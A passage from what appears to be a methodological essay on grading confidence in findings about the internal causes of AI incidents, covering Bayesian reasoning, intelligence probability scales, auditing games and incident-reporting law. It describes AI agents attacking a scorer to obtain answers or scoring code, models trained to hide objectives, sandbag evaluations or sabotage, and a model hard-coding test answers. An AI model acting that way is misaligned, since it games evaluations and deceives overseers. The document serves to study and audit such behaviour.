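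The estimate of primary motives distinguishes better between the explanations, but METR said that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the classifications carefully. The 100 agents had also all joined during the attack's busiest hour for recruitment, so the agents who started the attack may have had different reasons.

The matrix should also have a column for a third explanation. METR observed that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the broad hope of finding something interesting to share. This explanation fits nearly every row, partly because it is so vague. Vague explanations predict very little, so they rarely conflict with the evidence, and an analyst who only counts inconsistencies will rank them too highly.

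Heuer's last step is to identify what would change the conclusion. One useful experiment would give some agents the full code of a strict scorer, and others the records of past runs with everything about scoring removed. If the code prevented many more attacks than the records did, METR's explanation would become much stronger. Telling agents truthfully that no scorer would read their transcripts wouldn't separate the two main motives, because the agents could then submit the flags they had already generated and would have no reason to look for either answers or the scorer's code.

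Nobody can run this experiment on the main model while it remains deactivated, but researchers could run it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available and was the model behind a small share of the attackers. The result would be informative, although it might not apply to the other attackers.

### Likelihood ratios

Heuer suggests that analysts can replace the marks in a matrix with probabilities. For each cell, they estimate how likely they would be to see that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Dividing one hypothesis's figure by the other's gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the first over the second. Bayes' rule then gives the updated odds:

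new odds = old odds × P(evidence | scorer motive) / P(evidence | answer motive)

All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose we consider only these two motives and start by thinking them equally likely, which is odds of 1 to 1. We think there is a 90% chance that agents who could already generate the flags would still attack if they wanted to understand the scorer, and a 30% chance if they wanted answers. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. We also think there is an 80% chance that the AI analysis would name the scorer as the main motive if it was, and a 20% chance if it wasn't, which gives a ratio of 4. If the two items are independent, the odds become

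1 × 3 × 4 = 12 to 1,

or a probability of about 92% for the scorer motive.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If similar incidents had led us to expect the scorer motive only one time in ten, the starting odds would be 1 to 9, and the same evidence would raise its probability to only 57%. Heuer's count of inconsistencies leaves out starting odds unless the analyst enters them as evidence. Dhami and colleagues note that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when the hypotheses start with very unequal probabilities. This makes it more worrying that the analysts who used ACH in their trial paid less attention to the sizes of the tribes, which determined the starting odds.

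A report can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second AI agent summarises the same transcripts and also concludes that the scorer was the main motive. It read the same text as the first agent and probably shares its biases, so it was likely to agree whether or not the first was right. Giving the second summary another ratio of 4 would wrongly raise the odds to 48 to 1, or 98%.

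The correct likelihood ratio for the summary is its probability under one motive divided by its probability under the other, both given what the first analysis concluded. If those probabilities are 95% and 90%, the ratio is about 1.06, and the probability of being right stays at about 93%. Treating the summaries as independent would cut the apparent chance of being wrong from 7% to 2%, despite almost no new information.

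ACH does little to prevent this mistake. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, point out that judging the evidence one item at a time discourages analysts from considering how the items depend on one another. This is a serious problem in AI investigations because much of the evidence can come from the same text. An agent's chain of thought, a feature that responds to its words and a description of the resulting activations may look like three independent pieces of evidence when the last two only reflect the first.

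*Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns et al., 2005) shows how to represent an ACH problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram that can record which items of evidence depend on which others. A simpler precaution is to group evidence by its origin and give each group one ratio.

The ratios are still guesses, but a reader who disagrees with one can replace it. For example, someone who thinks the AI analysis of the agents' motives is worthless can set its ratio to 1 instead of 4, which lowers the probability of the scorer motive from 92% to 75%.

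## Which words should carry probability and confidence?

When an investigator puts a probability into words, readers may take them to mean a different probability. Sherman Kent describes learning this at the CIA in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 he and his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy staff asked what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman had assumed much lower odds.

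Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. The lowest odds anyone gave were about 20 to 80, and the highest were 80 to 20. This troubled him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the board had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on what it meant. People writing an AI incident report together could likewise agree on "seemed primarily motivated by" while meaning different things by it, and nobody would notice unless someone asked each of them for a number.

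Kent and a colleague drew up a table that matched phrases to odds. They started with eleven phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they cut the list to five. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Analysts were not to strengthen or weaken it with adjectives, as in "serious possibility".

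Kent also listed "we believe" as an accepted synonym for "probable". Anthropic used the phrase in both its July and September reports. Someone who knew Kent's list would read it as roughly 75%, but Anthropic may only have been stating its opinion.

### Three likelihood scales

Some of Kent's colleagues thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. Governments and scientific bodies have since adopted several. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set out the US scale in Directive 203, formally titled *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the British scale, known as the probability yardstick. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out a third scale for the Intergovernmental Panel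 on Climate Change (IPCC) in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
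| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

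These scales can describe past causes as well as future events. A UK Government news story about the war in Ukraine says that British analysts use the yardstick both to predict what will happen and to explain what has already happened.

The same word can stand for different probabilities on different scales. An investigator who gives a feature a 60% chance of having caused an incident could call it a "likely" cause in the US or British system, but not in the IPCC's. At 97%, the feature would be "almost certain" in the first two systems, while an IPCC author could correctly write "likely" or "very likely", because the IPCC's ranges overlap. Anthropic wrote that dropping some training tasks "likely did contribute" to Mythos 5's misalignment. A reader who doesn't know which scale Anthropic used, if any, can only guess that "likely" meant somewhere between 55% and 100%.

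Directive 203 probably suits incident reports best, because its ranges leave no gaps and overlap only at their endpoints. The British yardstick has no term for an exactly even chance. Kent wanted to ban phrases like its "realistic possibility", although the yardstick at least gives that phrase a range.

The ATSB warns against using words for low probability when evidence is missing, and the same applies to the middle of the scale. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

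### How readers interpret the terms

People may not follow a published scale. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews have found that individuals are fairly consistent in how they interpret probability words but differ a lot from one another. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers also adjust their interpretation according to how serious the consequences seem, so "unlikely" might suggest different odds in a sentence about a model deceiving its developer than in one about a formatting error.

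Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), tested the IPCC's probability terms on 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Laypeople generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they would tend to put "very likely" too low and "very unlikely" too high. Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the researchers worked, reported that adding numbers to the terms considerably improved communication.

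Even with the numbers in front of them, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions, according to an article for SciDev.Net by Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu told SciDev.Net that people's views about climate change may have influenced their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions. Reports on AI may have the same problem, since many readers already have strong views about whether models deceive people.

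Numerical ranges for probability terms help most when they appear next to the terms. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the Directive 203 terms on 924 people. Participants either saw the range in brackets after the term, could hover over the term to see it, could click to open the full table, or had no guidance. Interpretations matched the directive 66% of the time with the brackets and 32% with no guidance. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. An AI developer should therefore expect little benefit from defining "likely" in an appendix.

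Putting the number before the word may help. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues on the word "unlikely", which people often associate with things that never happen. When the word came first, as in "unlikely (20% chance)", people tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one.

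The number can also be more precise than the standard range. Budescu (2016) proposed letting IPCC authors write, for example, "likely (65%–75%)" when their data justify it. Replays will often justify this precision because they produce actual rates.

### Are analysts' probabilities any good?

British analysts usually avoid exact percentages because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure like 55% could make those judgements look too precise. According to a CIA article, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began a short-lived trial of percentages in two of its main types of report in January 1976.

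*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that the probabilities people estimate by intuition are often poorly calibrated, meaning that events they rate at 80%, for instance, don't happen 80% of the time. The usual error is overconfidence.

Professional analysts did much better in a study by Mandel and Barnes (2014), *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, which checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened. The analysts were good at giving higher probabilities to events that occurred than to events that didn't, and their probabilities were well calibrated overall. Their main error was underconfidence, so events they considered probable happened more often than they had estimated. They were more underconfident in difficult forecasts and in those that mattered more to policy.

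The study shows that analysts can produce meaningful probabilities without a formula, but not that investigators of AI incidents can do so for internal causes. An election forecaster can learn from the result, but an investigator who gives a concealment feature an 80% chance of having caused an incident may never find out whether it did. Investigators would therefore need to practice on cases in which the cause is already known.

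### Keeping confidence out of the same sentence

Directive 203 lets analysts state a confidence level as well as a likelihood, but not in the same sentence, because combining them can be ambiguous. "We have low confidence that the feature is likely to have caused the deletion" could mean that the probability is 70% but the evidence is thin, or that the feature probably didn't cause the deletion. Two sentences make the first meaning clear: "There is a 70% chance that the feature caused the deletion. We have low confidence in this estimate, because it rests on one probe reading."

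The rule came about because senior officials kept complaining about such sentences. In a 2019 research note, the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, traces the rule to guidance that a deputy director of national intelligence issued in 2013. ODNI added it to the directive in January 2015.

Probability and confidence still have to make sense together when they are stated in separate sentences. The university's note gives a fictional example. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" can reasonably be paired with moderate confidence, but the note treats "almost certainly" with low confidence as nonsensical.

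The mathematics of probability supports them, if low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the estimate. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities an investigator might hold after the next experiment, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average were lower than today's figure, the investigator should lower the figure now. So at 97%, the chance that the next experiment will cut the estimate to 50% or less can be at most

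(1 − 0.97) / (1 − 0.50) = 6%.

At 70%, the same calculation gives a chance of up to 60%, so an estimate of 70% can be much more fragile than one of 97%. If investigators call a cause "almost certain" but report low confidence, they have probably overstated the probability.

### What does a confidence level mean?

The more serious criticism of confidence levels is that nobody has properly defined them. The National Intelligence University points out that Directive 203 left the definitions to individual agencies, which disagreed. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes also contained unexplained confidence levels. Even after the 2015 rule about separate sentences,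 readers couldn't tell what a level meant.

The IPCC defines its confidence levels more fully. Its authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high, and then choose one of five levels. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell readers not to interpret these levels as probabilities. They also advise authors to use likelihood terms only when confidence is high or very high, so "likely" in an IPCC report should imply at least high confidence. However, Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes criticism that authors had applied the system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear.

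The British system is the most useful of the three for an incident report. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they had, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it. This explanation is more informative than the confidence level, just as the reasons for a GRADE rating are more informative than the grade. Adding "because we replayed the incident from only one starting point" to "moderate confidence" gives an outside expert something to check and suggests an obvious next test.

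### Access and confidence

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, August 2026) proposes linking confidence in AI investigations to how much of the system an investigator can reach. It distinguishes three kinds of access. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access includes records of the model's use, such as prompts, logs and tool calls, but not its internals. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

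Their main example is an invented AI assistant at a financial firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model has white-box access and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples, which counts as a high-confidence finding. The financial firm has grey-box access. It finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reaches a medium-confidence conclusion. A regulator with black-box access can show that the behaviour is systematic, but not whether it comes from the model or from its inputs, so its conclusion is low-confidence.

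Access limits what investigators can test. Outsiders usually can't intervene on a model's activations, so they can't have high confidence that a particular feature caused the behaviour. They also may not know whether they are testing the right model, because a developer can update it after an incident without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable record that links each observed behaviour to the exact version and settings that produced it. Insiders face limits too, because the activations from the incident may be overwritten almost immediately unless the developer was already recording them.

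But having access to a model doesn't show that anyone ran the right tests, or that the explanation passed them. In the example, the developer relies on training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples influenced an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such techniques are often approximate and hard to reproduce, and that investigators should treat them as indicators, not automatic proof. A better test would be to retrain the model without the poisoned examples and see whether it still promoted the fraudulent product. If the developer never did this, it missed a chance to test its explanation. If it did and the behaviour persisted, it should have much less confidence in its explanation, even with the same access.

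Anthropic's reports show that full access to a model is neither sufficient nor always necessary for good evidence. The company had full access when it made its mistaken July diagnosis. In September, it learned much less from reading activations, which required access to the model's internals, than from replaying edited transcripts, which an outsider could have done with only the transcript and permission to query the model.

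The right level of confidence also depends on the claim. Outsiders who run enough replays can have high confidence that one model attacks more often than another from a given point, because this is a claim about behaviour, but they can't be as confident about which feature is responsible.

Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they usually have the most access to a model and often the most to lose from an unflattering finding. If access alone determined confidence, readers would have to trust the developer's account over everyone else's. The British criteria avoid this, because a developer with excellent information could still get a low rating for a hasty analysis.

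Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold and not a validated standard, and have not tested it on a collection of real investigations. Their three kinds of access would work better as upper limits on confidence in claims about a model's internals. To justify a particular confidence level below the limit, investigators should list the tests their access allowed, say which they ran, and report the results.

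### Rewriting three vague sentences

Some common phrases in AI reports are vague because they lack a probability, but others need a different fix. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, makes the useful suggestion that authors state which claim their evidence supports and which stronger claim it doesn't. The following sentences about the deleted logs are invented examples.

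The first is "The activations are consistent with concealment." It needs a narrower claim, because the same activations may be just as consistent with routine tidying. Adding "very likely" would only make the sentence sound more scientific. Suppose the investigators had also watched the agent delete some old logs with permission. They could then write:

> A feature labelled "concealment" was active when the agent deleted the logs. It was about as active when the agent deleted old logs with permission, so its activity is not evidence for concealment over routine tidying.

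If they hadn't made the comparison, they should say so instead of the second sentence.

The second is "The deletion appears driven by the concealment feature." It needs a probability, because "appears" doesn't tell readers how sure the authors are and "driven" suggests a large effect without giving its size. The invented replays put the probability that the deletion needed the feature at 16–21%, but that range took the two deletion rates as exact. Allowing for sampling error with so few runs widens it to roughly 6–30%. A better version would be:

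> There is a 6–30% chance that the agent would have left the logs alone without this feature. We have only moderate confidence in this estimate because we replayed the incident from one starting point. We do not claim that the feature represents concealment.

No single term in Directive 203 covers 6–30%, so the authors are better off using the numbers alone.

The third is "We cannot rule out that the agent meant to hide its mistake." This is true of almost any explanation, whether its probability is 1% or 99%, so readers need to know why the authors can't rule it out. If they looked for signs of intent that they would expect to see and found none, they should give a low probability. METR had a reason of this kind for doubting that agents had faked records on a large scale. If the authors have hardly any evidence either way, they should state a confidence level and explain it:

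> We have low confidence in any judgement about whether the agent meant to hide its mistake, so we give no probability. We have its written reasoning from only one run, and we have not tested whether it also deletes logs that record no mistake.

From this version, other researchers can also see that they should test whether the agent deletes harmless logs just as often. If it does, it is much less plausible that the agent meant to hide its mistake.

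## Can stated confidence be checked where the cause is known?

Investigators of real incidents rarely learn whether the internal causes they named were right, so they can't check their calibration as Mandel and Barnes did with Canadian intelligence forecasts. Agreement among investigators is no substitute for this check, and the same is true of agreement among GRADE raters.

Investigators can instead practise on models whose internal cause is known because researchers planted it. The researchers usually fine-tune an ordinary model until it has a hidden habit or aim, and call the result a model organism. Other people, or AI agents, then try to find the planted cause, and the researchers mark their answers.

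### Auditing games

Researchers call this exercise an auditing game when the investigators work blind. In 2025 Anthropic ran one on a model it had trained to please the automated scorer that rewards a model during training, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams had several techniques available, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits their success to inspecting the features that a sparse autoencoder found active.

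That result comes from a single model, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Later studies therefore gave much of the work to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) paired a person with an agent. The pair identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

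AuditBench is a much larger set of games. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

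| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

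None of the three best tools uses the model's activations. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points in models with the tougher training against confessing.

Investigators also failed to follow up useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. In a real incident, investigators would have no known cause to check a confession against.

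Each investigator had ten guesses, so these success rates don't show how often its best guess was right. They measure only whether the investigator could identify a disposition. In an incident report, the investigator must also say whether the disposition produced a particular action.

### Known rules and known circuits

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted something closer to the cause of a single decision. They trained 720 models to answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

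For models that gave no explanation of their decisions, the investigator was right 75.0% of the time without a tool, 74.9% with sparse autoencoders and 73.3% with a tool for tracing circuits. Accuracy was highest, at 79.7%, with relevance patching. It estimates how much each fact affects the decision, whereas most of the other tools mainly reflected which facts the model was processing. A report that a feature "was active" has the same weakness, because it shows that the feature was associated with the decision but not that it affected the outcome.

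Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their rule truthfully and others to cite a false one. Reading the truthful explanations raised the investigator's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, and reading the false ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%. Someone investigating a real incident wouldn't know which kind of explanation they had.

Fine-tuning gives a model a chosen behaviour but doesn't specify which components produce it, so fine-tuned models can't show whether an investigator has found the right component. Researchers need networks with known circuits to check that. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes Tracr, a tool that converts a readable program into a working network. *InterpBench* (2024) presents 86 networks trained to implement known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one for the name-completion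 task that Munigety used. It tests five circuit-finding methods on them. The review warns that results on such artificial networks may not apply to ordinary ones, although the methods behaved similarly on InterpBench's networks and on naturally trained ones.

### Investigators who stated probabilities

AuditBench and Pando score answers as right or wrong, regardless of how sure the investigator was. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) instead had a team of three or four people state how likely each of five models was to be sandbagging, which means hiding its abilities during a test. Two of the models were sandbagging. The team had 160 person-hours to examine the models in the first phase, and another 80 in a second phase in which it could also train them.

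| Model | Sandbagging? | Stated probability, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

A standard way to score such answers is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability stated for claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The team's scores, calculated from the table, were 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second. The team would have done better in both phases by saying 50% every time.

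However, the team may not have believed its own numbers. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every harmless one at most 50%. Taylor and colleagues think this probably led it to exaggerate, and nine of its ten figures fit that explanation, being either above 90% or exactly 49%. The two 49% figures, for Oak and Maple, are also inconsistent with the team's other answers. The team gave both models a 60% chance of holding back on a particular task, and a model counted as sandbagging if it held back on even one, so both overall figures should have been at least 60%.

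The Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration. If an investigator believes a claim has probability p but states q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p.

The game also shows how a team can misjudge its evidence. Probes for deception gave strong readings on Cedar, but the team didn't trust them and relied mostly on transcripts and on how the models responded to different prompts. In the first phase, the team wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its distrust of the probes was reasonable, because harmless habits such as double negatives also set them off in other models. But five models are too few to work out how much weight the probes deserved.

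*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected probabilities from AI predictors on a much larger scale. Each predictor read a conversation and stated the probability that a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The researchers already knew the answer because they had made the edit and rerun the model. They scored the predictors on accuracy and on AUROC, which measures how reliably true claims receive higher probabilities than false ones. Neither measures calibration; for example, a predictor that halved all its probabilities would have the same AUROC. Calculating a Brier score from the same answers would be easy.

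### A calibration test

A test for incident investigators could combine parts of these studies. Researchers would plant dispositions in several models, run them as agents, and collect transcripts of any harmful actions. They would add transcripts of incidents caused by a faulty tool or an ambiguous instruction, so that an investigator who always blamed the model would score badly. For each incident, investigators would name one cause and state the probability that they were right.

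A planted disposition doesn't necessarily cause every harmful action that follows. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models kept any bad habits they already had. The researchers would therefore have to replay each incident with the original model. If it did the same thing just as often, they couldn't count the planted disposition as the known cause.

They would also need to decide in advance what counts as a correct answer. AuditBench includes a model that becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and some investigators mistook this for sycophancy. A lenient marker might accept that answer and make the investigators look better calibrated than they were.

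Suppose a team states 20 findings at 80% each, and 12 are correct. A calibrated team would expect 16. The probability that it would get 12 or fewer is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 12, ≈ 3%,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k findings are correct. So the team is probably overconfident. Its Brier score is (12 × 0.2² + 8 × 0.8²)/20 = 0.28, slightly worse than if it had said 50% every time. If it had said 60%, it would have scored 0.24 with the same 12 correct answers.

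The 3% figure assumes that the findings are independent. If they came from five models, and the team was either right or wrong about all four incidents from each model, then 12 out of 20 would amount to three out of five. A calibrated team would do that badly about 26% of the time. A good test therefore needs many different planted causes as well as many incidents.

Twenty findings are also too few to detect moderate overconfidence. A team that says 80% but is right 70% of the time would get 12 or fewer correct in only 23% of such tests. With 100 independent findings, a test equally strict on calibrated teams would catch this team's overconfidence about 70% of the time.

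### Are planted causes too easy to find?

The main objection to such a test is that a planted cause may be simpler or more visible than one that arises in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this objection with evidence from 33 models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues explain that an investigator can often find a planted behaviour by looking for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. They studied behaviours that had arisen without planting, and no such concept stood out. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Across all the behaviours, none of the three interpretability tools they tried improved the predictions.

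How easily interpretability tools can detect a planted behaviour also depends on how researchers planted it. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easy a quirk was to detect still varied widely. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed them into a normal stage of training, and generally harder still when a model had learned them from another model's answers.

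Planting a cause can also make it harder to find, because it can damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of Pando's models and found that their conversation and reasoning had deteriorated. They retrained the models with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words, tended to improve at revealing the hidden rule. If damage to the models caused some of the tools' failures, that weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that tools which fail on simple planted rules are unlikely to succeed in real audits.

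Investigators can stay calibrated on harder cases by lowering their stated probabilities as their accuracy falls, but they may not notice that they need to. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. A team that learned to state 50% confidence on the easiest group and kept doing so on the hardest would be right less than half as often as it claimed.

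To answer the objection, researchers should plant causes in several ways, including during ordinary training, and discard any models this damages. They should also include natural behaviours whose causes they have established by experiment, and report calibration separately for each group. If a team's 80% claims are correct about 80% of the time in every group, its figures for real incidents deserve more trust. If they are correct less often as the cases become more realistic, readers should assume that the team is overconfident about real incidents too. The natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied can provide only part of this test, because the causes they verified were in the prompt, and a team could be well calibrated about those but overconfident about features.

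## What would a graded finding say, and do reporting rules ask for one?

Developers must report some AI incidents to governments even though nobody has tested how well calibrated their investigators are. The EU, California and New York have all written rules for these reports, but none requires a developer to say how sure it is of the cause.

### What the rules require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and medical care. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues give shorter limits of ten days after a death and two days after a serious and irreversible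 disruption of critical infrastructure. They also quote the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes harm that a system causes indirectly.

"Reasonable likelihood" only determines when a provider must report. The provider doesn't have to say how likely the link is. The link is between the system as a whole and the harm, so a provider could establish it without knowing whether the fault lay in the model, its instructions or one of its tools. For deaths, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, describes the trigger as a "reasonable suspicion of causality". That seems to be a lower threshold, but neither threshold is given as a number.

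Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, explains that providers may submit an incomplete report before they understand what happened and a complete one later. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Investigators who want to remove features or retrain the model should therefore work on a copy.

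The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced more detailed instructions. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gave 2 August 2026 as the date the final version should apply. But in July 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which probably delays the practical effect of Article 73 too.

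act legal remarks that one would expect the template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This would be valuable for causes in particular. Anthropic took 41 days to replace its July diagnosis with the September one, and somebody who found only the first report in a regulator's files would need to know that it was provisional. act legal's list of deadlines includes updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, which would have left enough time for the revision.

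Developers of general-purpose models can also sign the EU's Code of Practice. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which called for the "chain of events" behind an incident and a "root cause analysis", and point out that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on. The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the root cause analysis, in which signatories describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. An internal cause could be one of those factors, but a developer could complete the analysis without looking for one.

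California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving the most capable models. Sidhu and colleagues report that developers have 15 days to notify the state, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The notice gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to give a cause. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition.

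One part of that definition still requires a judgement close to one about internal causes. An incident can qualify if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore have to decide whether a model's false statement was deception or a mistake. Investigators could not decide this for Mythos 5, which kept writing that the real internet was simulated. The package incident would probably not have qualified anyway, because nobody reported an injury and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

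Public databases have looser requirements. The AI Incident Database accepts "alleged" harms and near misses in which an AI system is "implicated", so submitters don't need to establish a cause. One of the classification schemes it hosts, Goals, Methods, and Failures, marks technical causes, such as biased training data, as "known" or "potential". These labels are the closest any of these systems comes to a confidence statement, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. Another scheme, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, classifies causes partly by whether they were intentional. Marking an AI system's action as intentional is a claim about motive, and it deserves at least as much caution as METR's statement about the Hugging Face attack.

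METR has proposed more demanding requirements. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Investigators would ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Internal causes would then be a standard part of an investigation, and developers would need a way to say how well they had established those causes.

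### A format for findings

A developer could answer the same eight questions about every cause it names.

| Field | What the author writes | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and causal level | One sentence about what happened or would have happened, marked as association, intervention or counterfactual | Pearl's three levels |
| Scope | Whether the claim is about a general tendency or this incident | Epidemiology and accident investigation |
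| Evidence and grade | The main tests, with a GRADE rating and the reason for each step down | Medical guidelines |
| Rivals | Each rival explanation, marked as ruled out, weakened, open, untested or also a cause | Analysis of Competing Hypotheses |
| Likelihood | A term from Directive 203 with its numerical range | Intelligence analysis, following Kent |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low, with reasons, in a separate sentence | British and American intelligence analysis |
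| Access limits | What the investigators could not reach, and which available tests they did not run | Digital forensics and METR's investigation |
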